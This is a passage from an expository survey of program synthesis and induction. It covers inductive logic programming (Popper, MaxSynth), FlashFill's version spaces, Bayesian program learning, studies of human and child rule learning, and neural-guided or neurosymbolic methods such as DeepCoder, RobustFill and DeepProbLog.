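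*Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Failures* (2021) extends Popper to identify which part of a failed program caused the failure. If Popper had begun with the rule "the first item of both A and A reversed", the condition about the first item would be enough on its own to make the rule fail on "laura". The learner can therefore exclude every rule with the same condition, including shorter ones that the original constraints would not have excluded.

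### Storing every program that fits

Popper stores constraints on what the answer can be, while FlashFill, the Excel feature, stores all the programs that fit the examples. Researchers call such a set of hypotheses a version space, and it can be far too large to write out.

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2016), a revision of a 2011 conference paper, describes a language for string-processing programs and an algorithm that finds them from examples. A basic program joins pieces of text, each of which is a constant, a substring of the input, or the result of a loop. The program can locate the ends of a substring by counting characters or by matching a pattern, for example to find the start of the second run of capital letters.

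Suppose a user types "A.T." next to "Alan Turing". FlashFill builds a graph with five nodes, numbered 0 to 4, for the positions before, between and after the four characters of the output. An edge leads from each node to every later one, which makes ten edges, one for each stretch of the output. FlashFill then labels each edge with all the expressions that could produce its text. Four of the edges look like this:

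| Edge | Text | Some of its labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | A | the constant "A"; the first character; the first run of capitals |
| 1 → 2 | . | the constant "." |
| 2 → 3 | T | the constant "T"; the sixth character; the second run of capitals; the last run of capitals |
| 0 → 4 | A.T. | the constant "A.T."; a loop that prints each run of capitals followed by a dot |

Every path from node 0 to node 4, with one label chosen for each edge, is a program that turns "Alan Turing" into "A.T.".

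Suppose there are 20 ways to describe each of the four positions where "A" and "T" begin and end in the input. Each letter then has 20 × 20 = 400 substring expressions, plus a constant. Even without loops, the graph represents 162,408 programs, but it needs to store only ten constants and 80 position descriptions. The saving grows quickly with the length of the output. There are 2,048 ways to divide the 12 characters of a phone number such as "425-706-7709" into consecutive pieces, but only 78 stretches of text to explain.

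Now the user adds "Claude Shannon" → "C.S.". FlashFill builds a second graph and intersects it with the first, keeping only the programs that are in both. This removes the constants "A" and "T", as well as "the sixth character", because the "S" is the eighth. The second run of capitals, the last run of capitals and the loop remain. They would turn "Ada King Lovelace" into "A.K.", "A.L." and "A.K.L." respectively, so the system still has to rank them. It can also prompt the user about an input for which the remaining programs give different outputs. Gulwani reports that the prototype took less than a tenth of a second per round on average and typically needed one to four rounds.

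If no basic program fits all the examples, FlashFill sorts the examples into groups that each fit a single program, then learns conditions that tell the groups apart. This lets it learn to extract the month from dates written with slashes, dots or hyphens.

*FlashMeta* (Polozov and Gulwani, 2016) describes more than ten existing tools as versions of one general algorithm. The algorithm relies mainly on witness functions, which run operations backwards. For example, given the text that a substring operation should return, the witness function finds the positions in the input that would produce it. The algorithm can then split the problem of finding a whole program into smaller problems of finding its parts, and it uses ordinary search where deduction isn't enough.

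### Types and constraints

Type-directed enumeration lists programs in order but skips those that combine incompatible types of value. In the toy language, `reverse` and `sort` take a list and return a list, while `cons` takes a number and a list. Of the roughly two million strings of seven symbols, only 24,445 give every function the right number of arguments, and only 1,094 of those also have the right types and return a list. An enumerator that builds expressions from correctly typed parts never generates the rest. Types only delay the exponential growth, however, because the number of programs still roughly triples with each additional symbol.

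An enumerator can also merge expressions that give the same results on all the example inputs. If [1 2 3] is the only input, `(sort x)` gives the same result as `x`, so the enumerator can build longer programs from just one of them. If an example with an unsorted list is added later, the enumerator has to separate them again.

Constraint-based synthesis treats the program as the unknown in a logical formula. Le Goues (2020), in *Lecture Notes*, writes the general problem as ∃P ∀x φ(x, P(x)), which means that there is a program P whose output P(x) meets the specification φ for every input x. When the specification is a set of examples, x ranges only over the example inputs.

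Suppose the program must have the form `(f (g x))`, where f and g are each `reverse` or `sort`, and it must turn [5 2 9] into [9 5 2]. The output isn't in ascending order, so f can't be `sort` and must be `reverse`. Then g must return [2 5 9], so it is `sort`. A solver can make deductions like these for much larger formulas, in which each choice of function is a separate variable.

Solvers can also use partial descriptions of what a function does. In Neo, a system Cropper and Morel discuss, the description of `head` includes the fact that the first item of a list is no larger than the list's largest item. If the desired output is 12 and the largest number in the input is 9, Neo can reject every unfinished program that applies `head` directly to the input. Because such descriptions leave out detail, some programs that cannot succeed still pass the check. Some languages are also hard to describe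 to a solver. Polozov and Gulwani cite the selectors that pick out parts of a web page, because a formula describing them would have to cover how a browser renders the page.

### Mislabelled examples

These methods all rely on programs having an exact meaning. Popper can exclude a program it has never run because logic determines how an extra condition or rule changes the conclusions. The exact meaning also lets people inspect the learned program. In the early 1990s, the ILP system Golem learned rules for predicting which of two drugs is more active. One rule compares the drugs by properties such as the flexibility of the chemical group at a particular position. A chemist can read that rule and test it on new compounds.

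Exactness also helps explain why a few examples can be enough. According to Cropper and Dumančić, ILP systems often generalise from a single example. The language and background knowledge supply much of the information, and the examples are needed only to select among the programs that these allow.

A strict learner has trouble with wrong labels. If someone lists "a" for "emma" as a negative example, Popper will judge the correct rule too general and discard it, along with every program that contains it. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes how a wrong positive example makes the learner add a rule just to cover it, so the program grows and overfits.

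People often object that ILP can't handle noise. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, call this unfounded, because most ILP systems tolerate some errors. The systems that did so, however, mostly struggled with recursion and couldn't guarantee the best program, while those that were good at recursion mostly needed clean data. Their system, MaxSynth, combines these abilities by looking for the program with the lowest value of

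cost = number of literals + false positives + false negatives

MaxSynth minimizes a crude description length, the number of literals in a program plus the number of exceptions. A literal is one of the basic statements in a rule, so the rule "B is the last item of A if C is A reversed and B is the first item of C" has three. Suppose there are 100 positive examples and one of them is wrong. The correct rule has three literals and one exception, for a total of 4. Covering the wrong example with another rule takes at least two more literals, which brings the total to at least 5, so MaxSynth returns the correct rule alone and leaves the wrong example as an exception.

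A program that makes mistakes can now be the best one, so MaxSynth needs weaker constraints than Popper. For example, if a program covers only three positive examples, a stricter version with more than three literals can't be part of the best program, because it would add more literals than it would prevent errors. On one game-playing task with 10% noise, these constraints still reduced the number of programs that MaxSynth considered from 21,025 to 136.

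When Hocquette and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the training examples in a list-reversal task, MaxSynth still reached 100% accuracy, while Popper fell to 52%. Across 42 tasks, MaxSynth was significantly more accurate than Popper on 25 and less accurate on four. On a game with 30% noise, MaxSynth was over 90% accurate, while Popper and an older system, Aleph, were below 55%. On four tasks using real data about Alzheimer's drugs, MaxSynth's accuracy was lower, at 63% to 76%, and Aleph did better on one.

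Tolerating errors can reduce accuracy when the data are clean. On one noise-free game task, Popper found a program of 11 literals that was always right on the test data. MaxSynth chose a program of five literals that got two training examples wrong, because 5 + 2 is less than 11, and its accuracy was only 75%. The problem is worse with very few examples. Popper's original illustration had two positive examples. An empty program covers neither, so its total would be 2, while the correct rule's total is 3, so MaxSynth would learn nothing.

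Hocquette and Cropper (July 2026) confirm this weakness in a much larger study, *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*. They extended Popper to find provably optimal programs under seven cost functions and compared the functions on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains. No cost function was best everywhere. The description-length cost did significantly worse than the others with fewer than ten positive examples, but it did best with more than 100. Its average accuracy was 83%, against 88% for simply minimising training errors.

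Hocquette and Cropper also tested whether it helps to choose the smallest program among those with equally few errors. This choice made a statistically significant difference on artificial tasks but not on real-world ones. Accuracy rose by one percentage point on Zendo, a game in which players guess a hidden rule, and fell by four on the Alzheimer's data. These results support the view that a preference for short programs helps when short programs generated the data. The test is unusually direct because earlier studies did not separate the effect of the cost function from the effects of an imperfect search.

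A more careful measure of description length can recover some of what the crude one loses. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) counts the bits needed to send a rule, its error rates, and then the examples. In the paper's illustration, the possible examples are the numbers 0 to 9, with 2 and 5 as positive examples and 3 as a negative one. The rule "X is prime" covers four numbers, including all three examples, so it takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits to specify which three of the four appeared. With a rule that accepted all ten numbers, this would take log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. The whole message for the prime rule takes 17.5 bits.

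This penalty for vague rules makes it possible to learn from positive examples alone. With only positive examples, no rule scores better under MaxSynth than one that accepts everything, because that rule is short and makes no errors. Sharma and colleagues report an advantage of about 9 percentage points with only positive examples, 26 with only negative ones, and 7 with a single training example. They found no significant difference on ordinary tasks or on tasks with 10% to 50% added noise. Their method handles noise through a likelihood and, unlike MaxSynth, needs the user to supply a prior over the rule's error rates. Their search also isn't guaranteed to find the best program, whereas MaxSynth's is.

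### Perception and the design of languages

Better cost functions don't help with raw perception, because an ILP system starts from facts, not pixels. Hocquette and Cropper's comparison includes image reasoning, but the learner receives images that people have already converted to symbolic form. They represent the coloured grids of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, as relations and photographs as a database of descriptions. Something else has to recognise the objects, and any mistake it makes reaches the learner as a false fact.

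People also have to choose the language, and the choice can decide how hard a task is. With `reverse` in the background knowledge, the rule for the last item of a list has three literals. Cropper and Dumančić's version without it needs two rules and seven literals. One rule covers single-item lists, and the other recursively defines the last item of a list as the last item of its tail. Given the same examples, a learner that can't handle recursion would succeed with `reverse` and fail without it. Cropper and Dumančić call choosing suitable restrictions on the language a major challenge for ILP.

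Gulwani based FlashFill's language on a study of Excel help forums, looking at which text-editing tasks people struggled with and how they described them. Gulwani left out some standard features of pattern matching, such as a choice between alternatives inside a pattern, because they would have made listing the patterns that match too slow. Building a robust prototype took a year, and the Excel team needed another six months to turn it into a product. With FlashMeta, industrial developers built similar tools about seven times faster on average, partly because they could reuse operations whose witness functions someone had already written. They still had to decide which operations their users would need.

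## Bayesian inference over programs

MaxSynth penalizes a wrong prediction as much as an extra literal, which is convenient but arbitrary. In Bayesian program induction, the trade-off between program length and errors follows from the prior, which sets the penalty for length, and the likelihood, which sets the penalty for errors.

### A grammar as a prior

Solomonoff's universal prior is uncomputable, so researchers usually use a probabilistic context-free grammar instead. Such a grammar lists the ways to build each kind of expression and gives each way a probability. In the toy language, a list expression L can be `x`, `nil`, `(reverse L)`, `(sort L)` or `(cons N L)`, and a number N can be `1`, `2` or `3`. Suppose each list option has probability 1/5 and each number 1/3. The grammar generates a random program by starting with L and replacing each L or N with a randomly chosen option until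 none remain. The program's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of these choices.

`(reverse x)` takes two choices, so its prior is 1/25. `(reverse (sort x))` takes three, for a prior of 1/125. The constant list `(cons 3 (cons 2 (cons 1 nil)))` takes four list choices and three number choices, for a prior of 1/16,875. Longer programs are still less probable, but the constant list is now only 675 times less probable than `(reverse x)`. With 3 bits for every symbol, the factor was 32,768, because that code also assigned probability to meaningless expressions such as `(reverse 2)`.

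The options can have different probabilities. A researcher who expects many tasks that involve reversing lists can give `reverse` a higher probability. Some systems learn these probabilities from tasks they have already solved.

A grammar also limits what a learner can express. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* describes a system by Depeweg and colleagues for Bongard problems, visual puzzles in which the solver must find the rule separating six pictures on the left from six on the right. Their hand-written grammar of shapes, sizes and relations could handle only 39 of the 100 original problems, and the system found a suitable rule for 35 of those. But *A theory of memory for binary sequences* points out an advantage of a restricted language: one built from operations such as loops can describe any sequence and still be simple enough for a computer to calculate each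 sequence's complexity.

### The cost of a mistake

Taking −log₂ of both sides of Bayes' rule turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ P(program | examples) = −log₂ P(program) − log₂ P(examples | program) + log₂ Z

The first term on the right is the number of bits needed to write down the program, in a code that gives shorter descriptions to more probable programs. The second is the number of bits needed to write down the examples for someone who already has the program. Z is the same for every program, so the program with the highest posterior also has the shortest total description.

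Suppose there are ten data points, and each recorded output has a 5% chance of being wrong, with 100 equally likely wrong outputs. A point that the program predicts correctly then has probability 0.95 and takes 0.07 bits to encode. A point that it predicts incorrectly has probability 0.05/100 = 0.0005 and takes 10.97 bits. The table compares a 6-bit program with a 30-bit program that has exceptions built in and fits all ten points.

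| Program | Bits for the program | Bits for the hits | Bits for the misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bit rule, one miss | 6 | 0.67 | 10.97 | 17.6 |
| 6-bit rule, two misses | 6 | 0.59 | 21.93 | 28.5 |
| 6-bit rule, three misses | 6 | 0.52 | 32.90 | 39.4 |
| 30-bit rule, no misses | 30 | 0.74 | 0 | 30.7 |

If the short rule makes one miss, its total encoding is about 13 bits shorter than the long rule's, so it is about 8,800 times as probable. If it makes three misses, the long rule is about 400 times as probable as the short one. The exceptions in the long rule add 24 bits, so they make it the more probable rule only if they prevent at least three misses.

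This threshold depends on the assumed noise rate. If 30% of the outputs were wrong, three misses out of ten would be expected, and the short rule would score slightly better, at 34.7 bits to 35.1. A learner will therefore memorise errors if it assumes too little noise and dismiss real exceptions if it assumes too much.

English verbs follow a regular pattern but have exceptions. In *Unsupervised Learning by Program Synthesis* (2015), Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum looked for a program that turns a verb's stem into its inflected forms. They assumed a 10% chance that a form ignores the rule and has to be spelled out sound by sound, which adds bits to the total description length. The stems were also unknown, so the total included the bits needed to describe them. To minimise it, they asked a constraint solver for any solution, then repeatedly for a shorter one until none existed.

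### Programs with random output

The programs described so far always give the same output for the same input, and any noise comes from outside the program. A probabilistic program makes random choices itself, so it defines a probability distribution over outputs. Hwang, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2011), in *Inducing Probabilistic Programs by Bayesian Program Merging*, give the example of a program that draws trees. At each step, a branch has a 20% chance of ending in a flower and otherwise grows by another segment. Each flower has three petals of the same colour, chosen from two colours by a coin flip. The trees all share the structure set by the program, but its random choices make them vary in branch length and petal colour.

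The likelihood of a tree is the total probability of the sequences of random choices that would produce it. There may be many such sequences, so Hwang and colleagues estimate the likelihood by running the program many times while forcing it to produce the observed tree.

A learner can also find probabilistic programs from positive examples alone because a vaguer hypothesis makes the observed examples less probable, as with Sharma and colleagues' message length. Suppose a learner sees the strings ab, aabb and aaabbb. Program A picks a number n and prints n a's followed by n b's. Program B picks the number of a's and the number of b's independently. Each number is how many flips it takes to get heads with a coin that lands heads one-third of the time, so the probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 are 1/3, 2/9 and 4/27.

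Both programs can produce all three strings. Program A gives them a joint probability of 1/3 × 2/9 × 4/27 = 8/729. Program B has to pick each number twice, so its probability is the square of that, which is about 91 times smaller. Program A would therefore be more probable even if it were 6 bits longer, so the learner can prefer it without being told that aab is wrong.

### Editing a program step by step

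Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of sampling methods that can search for probable programs without calculating Z, which is a sum over infinitely many programs. In a common version for programs, each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a random part of the current program, such as `(sort x)` in `(reverse (sort x))`.
2. Replace it with a new part generated at random from the grammar, such as `x`.
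3. Compare the posteriors of the two programs. Z cancels out of the ratio.
4. Move to the new program if it is better. If it is worse, move only sometimes, and less often the worse it is. (The exact rule also corrects for some edits being easier to propose than others.)

In the long run, the sampler visits each program in proportion to its posterior probability. The grammar prior makes `(reverse x)` 5 times as probable as `(reverse (sort x))`. On the toy language's two examples, [1 2 3] → [3 2 1] and [5 2 9] → [9 2 5], its likelihood under the 5% noise model is 1,900 times as high, because only `(reverse x)` gets the second example right. The sampler would therefore spend 9,500 times as long on `(reverse x)`.

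The sampler can take a very long time to converge, since it may get stuck at a program that every small edit makes worse. To reduce this problem, researchers often run several samplers at different "temperatures". The hotter ones accept bad edits more readily, and the samplers occasionally swap programs.

Giving programs partial credit also helps the search. If the likelihood is 0 for every program that makes a mistake, a nearly correct program scores no better than a useless one, so the sampler gets no guidance. In *One model for the learning of language*, Yang and Piantadosi (2022) therefore assume a noise process that can delete characters from the end of a string and add others. A program that prints aaa then gets some credit for aaab. Their strings contain no such errors, so the noise model here mainly helps the search.

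Hwang and colleagues use edits differently, starting their search from a program that lists the examples and so fits them perfectly but does not generalise beyond them. The search then merges repeated pieces of code into shared functions, keeping several of the most promising versions at each stage.

### Learning a character from one example

The best-known application of these ideas is Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published in 2015 in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. They collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, recorded as both images and pen strokes. People can often recognise a new character after seeing it once, while the neural networks of the time typically needed many examples.

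BPL represents a character as a probabilistic program for drawing it. The program specifies the number of strokes, the smaller pen movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to the earlier ones. Each run adds random variation to the movements, so the drawings differ slightly. The system learned its library of movements and the probabilities of its choices from drawings in 30 alphabets. Given an image of a new character, it quickly proposes several ways someone might have drawn it and then refines the best ones.

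In the main test, people and models saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from its alphabet. The error rate was 4.5% for the 40 human participants, 3.3% for BPL, 13.5% for a standard convolutional network, and 8.0% for a network designed for this kind of task. When Lake and colleagues limited BPL to a single stroke per character, so that it could not compose characters from parts, its error rate rose to 14.0%, slightly above the standard network's.

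They also asked judges to tell BPL's drawings from people's. The judges were right 52% of the time for new examples of a given character, where guessing would give 50%, and 49% of the time for new characters in the style of an alphabet. When they watched videos of the characters being drawn, the judges were right 59% of the time, so the order and direction of BPL's strokes were less humanlike than its finished drawings.

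Neural networks later caught up on recognition, but with more training data. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reports that one network reached a 1.5% error rate after training on a set enlarged with rotated and distorted characters. Another popular method had a 4.0% error rate on an easier version of the test but 13.7% on the original. With only five background alphabets, its error rate rose to about 30%, while BPL's stayed near 4%. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) still listed BPL's result as the best earlier one on the original task without enlarged training data.

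The comparison isn't entirely even, because BPL learned from pen strokes as well as images, while the networks used only images. The single-stroke version is a better test of the program structure. The results show that inferring how someone drew a character is enough to match human performance on these tasks, but not that people do the same. BPL also misses some structure that people see, such as symmetry, parallel lines and the optional bar across a 7.

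### Learning a language from its sentences

Yang and Piantadosi addressed an old argument that children must be born with knowledge specific to language. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved that learners who see only correct sentences cannot identify every language in certain simple classes. Gold's proof allows for a worst case in which a parent chooses sentences to mislead the child. Yang and Piantadosi instead drew sentences at random and searched for probabilistic programs that generate them.

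Their sentences were strings of letters, from languages such as aⁿbⁿ, which contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Each a needs a matching b, much as each "if" in a nested sentence needs a "then". The programs used general string operations, logical operations, coin flips and calls to other functions or to themselves. In one set of tests, the system learned most of 56 simple languages, often from fewer than ten strings.

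For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the system found a compact solution that is easy to miss. The function F takes a string x, initially empty, and adds a b to it. F then prints an a, flips a coin to decide whether to print the longer string or call itself on it, and finally prints a c. Each call adds one a, one b and one c. The system was nearly perfect on this language after about 10 strings, while a learner that only memorised strings would need about 100,000 to do as well.

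The system also learned "any number of a's" more easily than "one, two or three a's", because the infinite language has a shorter program. A learner can therefore infer an infinite language from a finite set of sentences without being built to expect one.

The system failed to learn to generate all strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order. It closely approximated a small English-like grammar after a few hundred strings of word classes, but this took a week of computing on many processors. The tasks involved neither meanings nor a large vocabulary.

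Critics argued that the system learns "strings, not structures", whereas human language is built from nested phrases. Piantadosi and Yang (2022), in *Reply to Murphy and Leivada*, answer that a learner could not generalise as theirs does without finding structure behind the strings. The learner must find some structure, but two programs can generate the same strings through different structures, and the evaluation checked only the strings.

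Kodner and colleagues found that a model tracking only short runs of neighbouring symbols can also score well on the study's measure. Piantadosi and Yang (2022), in *Reply to Kodner et al*, point out that the critics tested the model only on languages it can represent, and show that it fails on others. They also say that their claim concerns what learners can infer, not how children do it. The study tested no children, so it mainly counts against the argument that learning these patterns is impossible without knowledge specific to language.

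### How people learn list rules

More direct evidence comes from experiments that compare people and programs on the same problems. In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) had people guess hidden rules that turn one list of numbers into another. In each of 11 rounds per rule, participants saw an input, typed their prediction and then saw the right answer. The analysis covered 389 people and 100 rules. Average accuracy was 52%, ranging from 87% on the easiest rule to 4% on the hardest. Most participants who described their programming experience had none.

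Rule and colleagues compared these results with six computer models. One, Fleet, uses the MCMC method described above. It matched people's accuracy when allowed 500,000 steps per round, but was much less accurate with 5,000. People's median response time was 14.7 seconds, so even 5,000 steps is a lot to attribute to a person.

Their own model, MPL, searches over metaprograms, which are programs that revise other programs. Suppose the example is [1 3 9 7] → [1 1 3 3 9 9 7 7]. MPL can solve it with three operations:

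1. Memorise the example as a rule that covers only this list.
2. Break that rule into steps. F of [1 3 9 7] is 1 1 followed by F of [3 9 7], which is 3 3 followed by F of [9 7], and so on.
3. Replace whatever differs between the steps with variables. F of a list is its first item twice, followed by F of the rest.

The result is an ordinary program that Fleet could also have found, but only through many random edits. MPL's prior averages the log probabilities of the metaprogram and the finished program, and the model did much worse when either was removed. With 5,000 steps per round, MPL still learned at 84% or more of its earlier rate. On average, the programs it found in 5,000 steps were more probable than those Fleet found in five million.

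This supports the idea that people take apart the examples rather than guess whole rules and test them. But Rule and colleagues built their benchmark largely around problems that suit MPL's operations. MPL also made no correct predictions on 12 of the 100 rules, and all 12 involve recursion. They include reversing a list, adding up its items and finding the largest one, and people's accuracy on each of these was well above 50%.

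In *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, Pitt, Leib and colleagues (2026) looked for similar abilities in 141 children aged 3 to 13, from the United States and from the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. In one experiment, 97 children watched an adult sort coloured balls into bins and then continued the pattern. The researchers hid parts of each child's sequence and tried to predict them from the rest. Among children who had not yet mastered counting, the best program was right 90% of the time. For 95 of the 97 children, the program model predicted behaviour better than models based on the frequencies of single actions, pairs or triplets.

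In another experiment, 43 Tsimane' children had to recreate patterns with new shapes and often at new lengths, so copying wasn't enough. In 45% of the tasks, their response exactly matched one of the expected answers. These results make simple association an unlikely explanation. They are weaker evidence for program induction, because the study didn't compare the program model with other models that can learn abstract rules.

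### How much do the primitives do?

A common objection to all these studies is that the researchers choose the primitives, and a good choice may account for much of the learner's success. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* connects this to a debate from the 1980s about whether concepts are innate, and notes that BPL starts from built-in symbols such as simple strokes. That is only partly fair, since BPL learned its stroke movements from the background drawings, but the idea that a character consists of strokes, movements and relations was built in. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are controversial, but considered them necessary for learning from so little background data.

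*Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* raises a more specific concern about the language study. Most of the study's list operations are basic, but `insert` puts one string in the middle of another, which makes nested patterns easy to build. The programs for aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ that Yang and Piantadosi print don't use `insert`, so at least those successes don't depend on it.

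Yang and Piantadosi also reply to the charge that an infinite space of programs builds in more than a single grammar would. They cite Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that contains every possible book. A few words describe the whole library, while a typical book in it takes far longer to specify. Similarly, a few primitives are enough to define all programs. This answers the objection about the size of the space, but not the one about the choice of primitives.

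The metaprogram operations can explain why MPL searched faster than Fleet, but the basic primitives can't, because they were nearly the same in most of the models. Rule and colleagues chose both the operations and the primitives, and they agree that different primitives would almost certainly change the results. Pitt and colleagues accept that other primitives might fit their own data equally well.

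A choice of primitives can also be tested as a hypothesis about the mind. Romano, Salles and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian validation of grammar productions for the language of thought*, propose adding many other options to the researcher's grammar and checking whether the data still favour the original ones. MPL's failures provide a test of this kind. Most people made correct predictions about reversed lists and MPL did not, so its operations can't be all that people use. A revised set would pass a stronger test if it also predicted which rules people find hard in an experiment its designers had not seen.

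## Neural networks that guide, complete or replace a program

The samplers in the Bayesian studies propose random edits and use the examples only to decide which ones to keep. A person who sees the output [−12 −20 −32 −36 −68], by contrast, may notice that the numbers decrease and are all multiples of 4, and so try sorting and multiplication early. Neural networks can learn to recognize such clues.

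Researchers have combined neural networks with programs in four ways. A network can guide the search for a program, or it can be a component that a program calls, for example to read a handwritten digit. Researchers can also represent the choice of program as a set of continuous weights and adjust them with the methods used to train networks. Finally, a network can do a program's job without anyone writing a program. Results from one approach often don't carry over to the others.

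### Guiding the search

Guidance from a neural network can greatly shorten the search for a program. Suppose the right program takes ten choices, and a fixed prior gives the right option a probability of 1/8 each time. The program then has a probability of (1/8)^10 = 2^−30. At most 2^30 programs can be that probable, because the probabilities add up to at most 1, so a search that tries the most probable programs first needs at most about a billion tests. If a network that has seen the examples raises each probability to 1/2, the search needs at most 2^10 = 1,024 tests. At a million tests per second, the search then takes at most about a millisecond, instead of up to 18 minutes.

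However, the search takes much longer when the network is confidently wrong. If the network gives nine of the ten right options a probability of 1/2 each but the tenth only 1/1,024, the program takes 19 bits and the limit rises to 524,288 tests. If the tenth gets a probability of zero, the search never finds the program.

*DeepCoder* guides a conventional search with a neural network that predicts which of 34 functions appear somewhere in the program. The output above is for one of the paper's examples, a program that keeps the negative numbers in a list, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the result. The search starts with the functions given the highest probability and adds more whenever it fails, so a wrong prediction slows the search but doesn't rule out the answer. The paper assumes that searching programs of T steps with C functions takes time proportional to C^T. A five-step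 search would then take about 45 million units of time with all 34 functions, but 32,768 with eight functions that include the ones needed.

On three-step programs, the network reduced the time limit needed to solve 60% of the tasks from 861 to 27 milliseconds. A depth-first search became only about 3 times faster, perhaps because it needs information about which function comes first, not just which ones appear. A network trained on four-step programs also sped up the search for five-step ones. But the language had no loops and could express solutions to only the simplest programming competition problems. The examples also used numbers as large as 256, which probably made them more informative than typical examples.

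The *DeepCoder* team also tried having a network write the whole program, one token at a time, but this performed as well as the other methods only on programs of one or two steps. RobustFill, published a few months later, made the approach work for text editing. Devlin and colleagues trained their network on 256 million random programs in a language similar to FlashFill's. Given four examples, the network writes many candidate programs, and the system runs them all and keeps the most probable one that fits the examples.

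RobustFill solved 92% of 205 real spreadsheet tasks, where a task counted as solved only if all six held-out outputs were right. The best earlier neural system solved 34%. Excel's FlashFill also solved 92%, but its developers had built it using these same tasks. RobustFill needed a wide search to do this well. When the network wrote only one program per task, that program fitted the examples in only about half the tasks.

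Devlin and colleagues also added random typos to the examples. RobustFill lost about 2 percentage points for each wrong character, while one or two were enough to make FlashFill almost useless. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) agrees that neural synthesisers generally tolerate noise better than symbolic ones, but notes that purely neural ones can't guarantee a correct program. The comparison with FlashFill also tested more than the network, because Devlin and colleagues had included typos in the training data and chose the program whose outputs needed the fewest character edits instead of requiring an exact match. A symbolic system can relax that requirement too, as MaxSynth does.

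*Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2020) measured the value of checking candidates more directly. Its network reads examples of nonsense words paired with sequences of colours and proposes a complete set of translation rules. The full version tests up to about 1,000 proposals in 30 seconds, while a reduced version accepts the network's first answer. When the hidden sets had more rules than any in training, the full version stayed at least 95% accurate, but the reduced version did not.

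Guidance of this kind has a Bayesian interpretation. These networks learn from programs produced by a random generator, which acts as a prior. A network scored on the log probability it gives to the true program does best, on average, by outputting the posterior over programs. *DeepCoder* approximates only part of this posterior, because it predicts each function separately and ignores which functions tend to occur together. Training a network in advance to give approximate answers to inference problems is called amortised inference, and DreamCoder's recognition model also works this way. The training takes a lot of computation, but each new task then takes little. The approximation gets worse as the generator's output differs more from the tasks people actually have. Pretrained language models are now often used to propose programs instead.

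### A network inside a program

In DeepProbLog, by Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), a logical rule can call a neural network. Their main example uses pairs of handwritten digits, each pair labelled only with its sum. A person writes the rule that the label is the sum of the two digits, and the network has to learn to read the individual digits from these labels.

Suppose the label is 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1. For the second image, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. The digits could be 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, so the probability of the label is

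0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5

Increasing the probability that the first image is a 0 by 0.01 would raise this total by 0.006. The same increase for a 1 would raise it by only 0.002. Training therefore pushes the network towards classifying the first image as a 0, and over many such adjustments the network learns to recognise the digits.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared this with an ordinary network that chooses directly among the 19 possible sums.

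| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Network alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |

The rule helps most when data are scarce, although with 300 pairs DeepProbLog's accuracy varied a lot between runs. The digit reader also reached 93% accuracy in a program for adding two-digit numbers, without further training.

Training can fail when incorrect classifications also satisfy the rule. In one experiment, the third of three images showed the sum of the first two. The network soon learned to classify every image as 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. Manhaeve and colleagues fixed this by penalising the network for always giving the same answer. In another experiment, the labels recorded only whether two coins showed the same side. Of 100 runs, 56 found no solution, and 33 found one that fitted the labels but not the intended meanings,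 for example by swapping heads and tails. Adding ten examples that identified one of the coins raised the share of intended solutions from 11% to 92%.

In most of these experiments, a person supplied the program and the learner fitted one part of it. Manhaeve and colleagues describe three of their tasks as program induction, but there too the learner only fills gaps in a program that someone else has written. In the sorting task, for instance, it learns only whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the completed program sorted lists of 64 without a mistake, but the rest of the sorting method was already in place, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

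A network can also fill a gap temporarily, to help find the code that belongs there. The system NEAR, which Chaudhuri describes, found the rule for sniffing mice mentioned earlier this way. It starts with unfinished programs such as "if … then … else …", puts a neural network in each gap, and trains the networks on the data. If the result is still poor, the search can move to a more promising unfinished program, because a large enough network can imitate ordinary code, so such code is unlikely to do much better in the gaps. The finished rule was 87% accurate, compared with 89% for a recurrent neural network that nobody could read. The method is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal program only if the temporary networks are trained well, which isn't certain.

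### Gradient descent over programs

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can select between the programs `sort` and `reverse` if their outputs are blended, even though one program can't be moved slightly towards the other. On the input [5 2 9], `reverse` gives [9 2 5] and `sort` gives [2 5 9]. Let w be the weight on `reverse` and 1 − w the weight on `sort`. The blended program's first output is then 9 with probability w and 2 with probability 1 − w, and the other two positions work the same way. If the right output is [9 2 5], scoring each position separately gives a total loss of −3 log₂ w bits, which is 3 bits when w is 1/2 and zero when w is 1. Gradient descent changes w in small steps that reduce the loss, so it ends up selecting `reverse` without needing a neural network.

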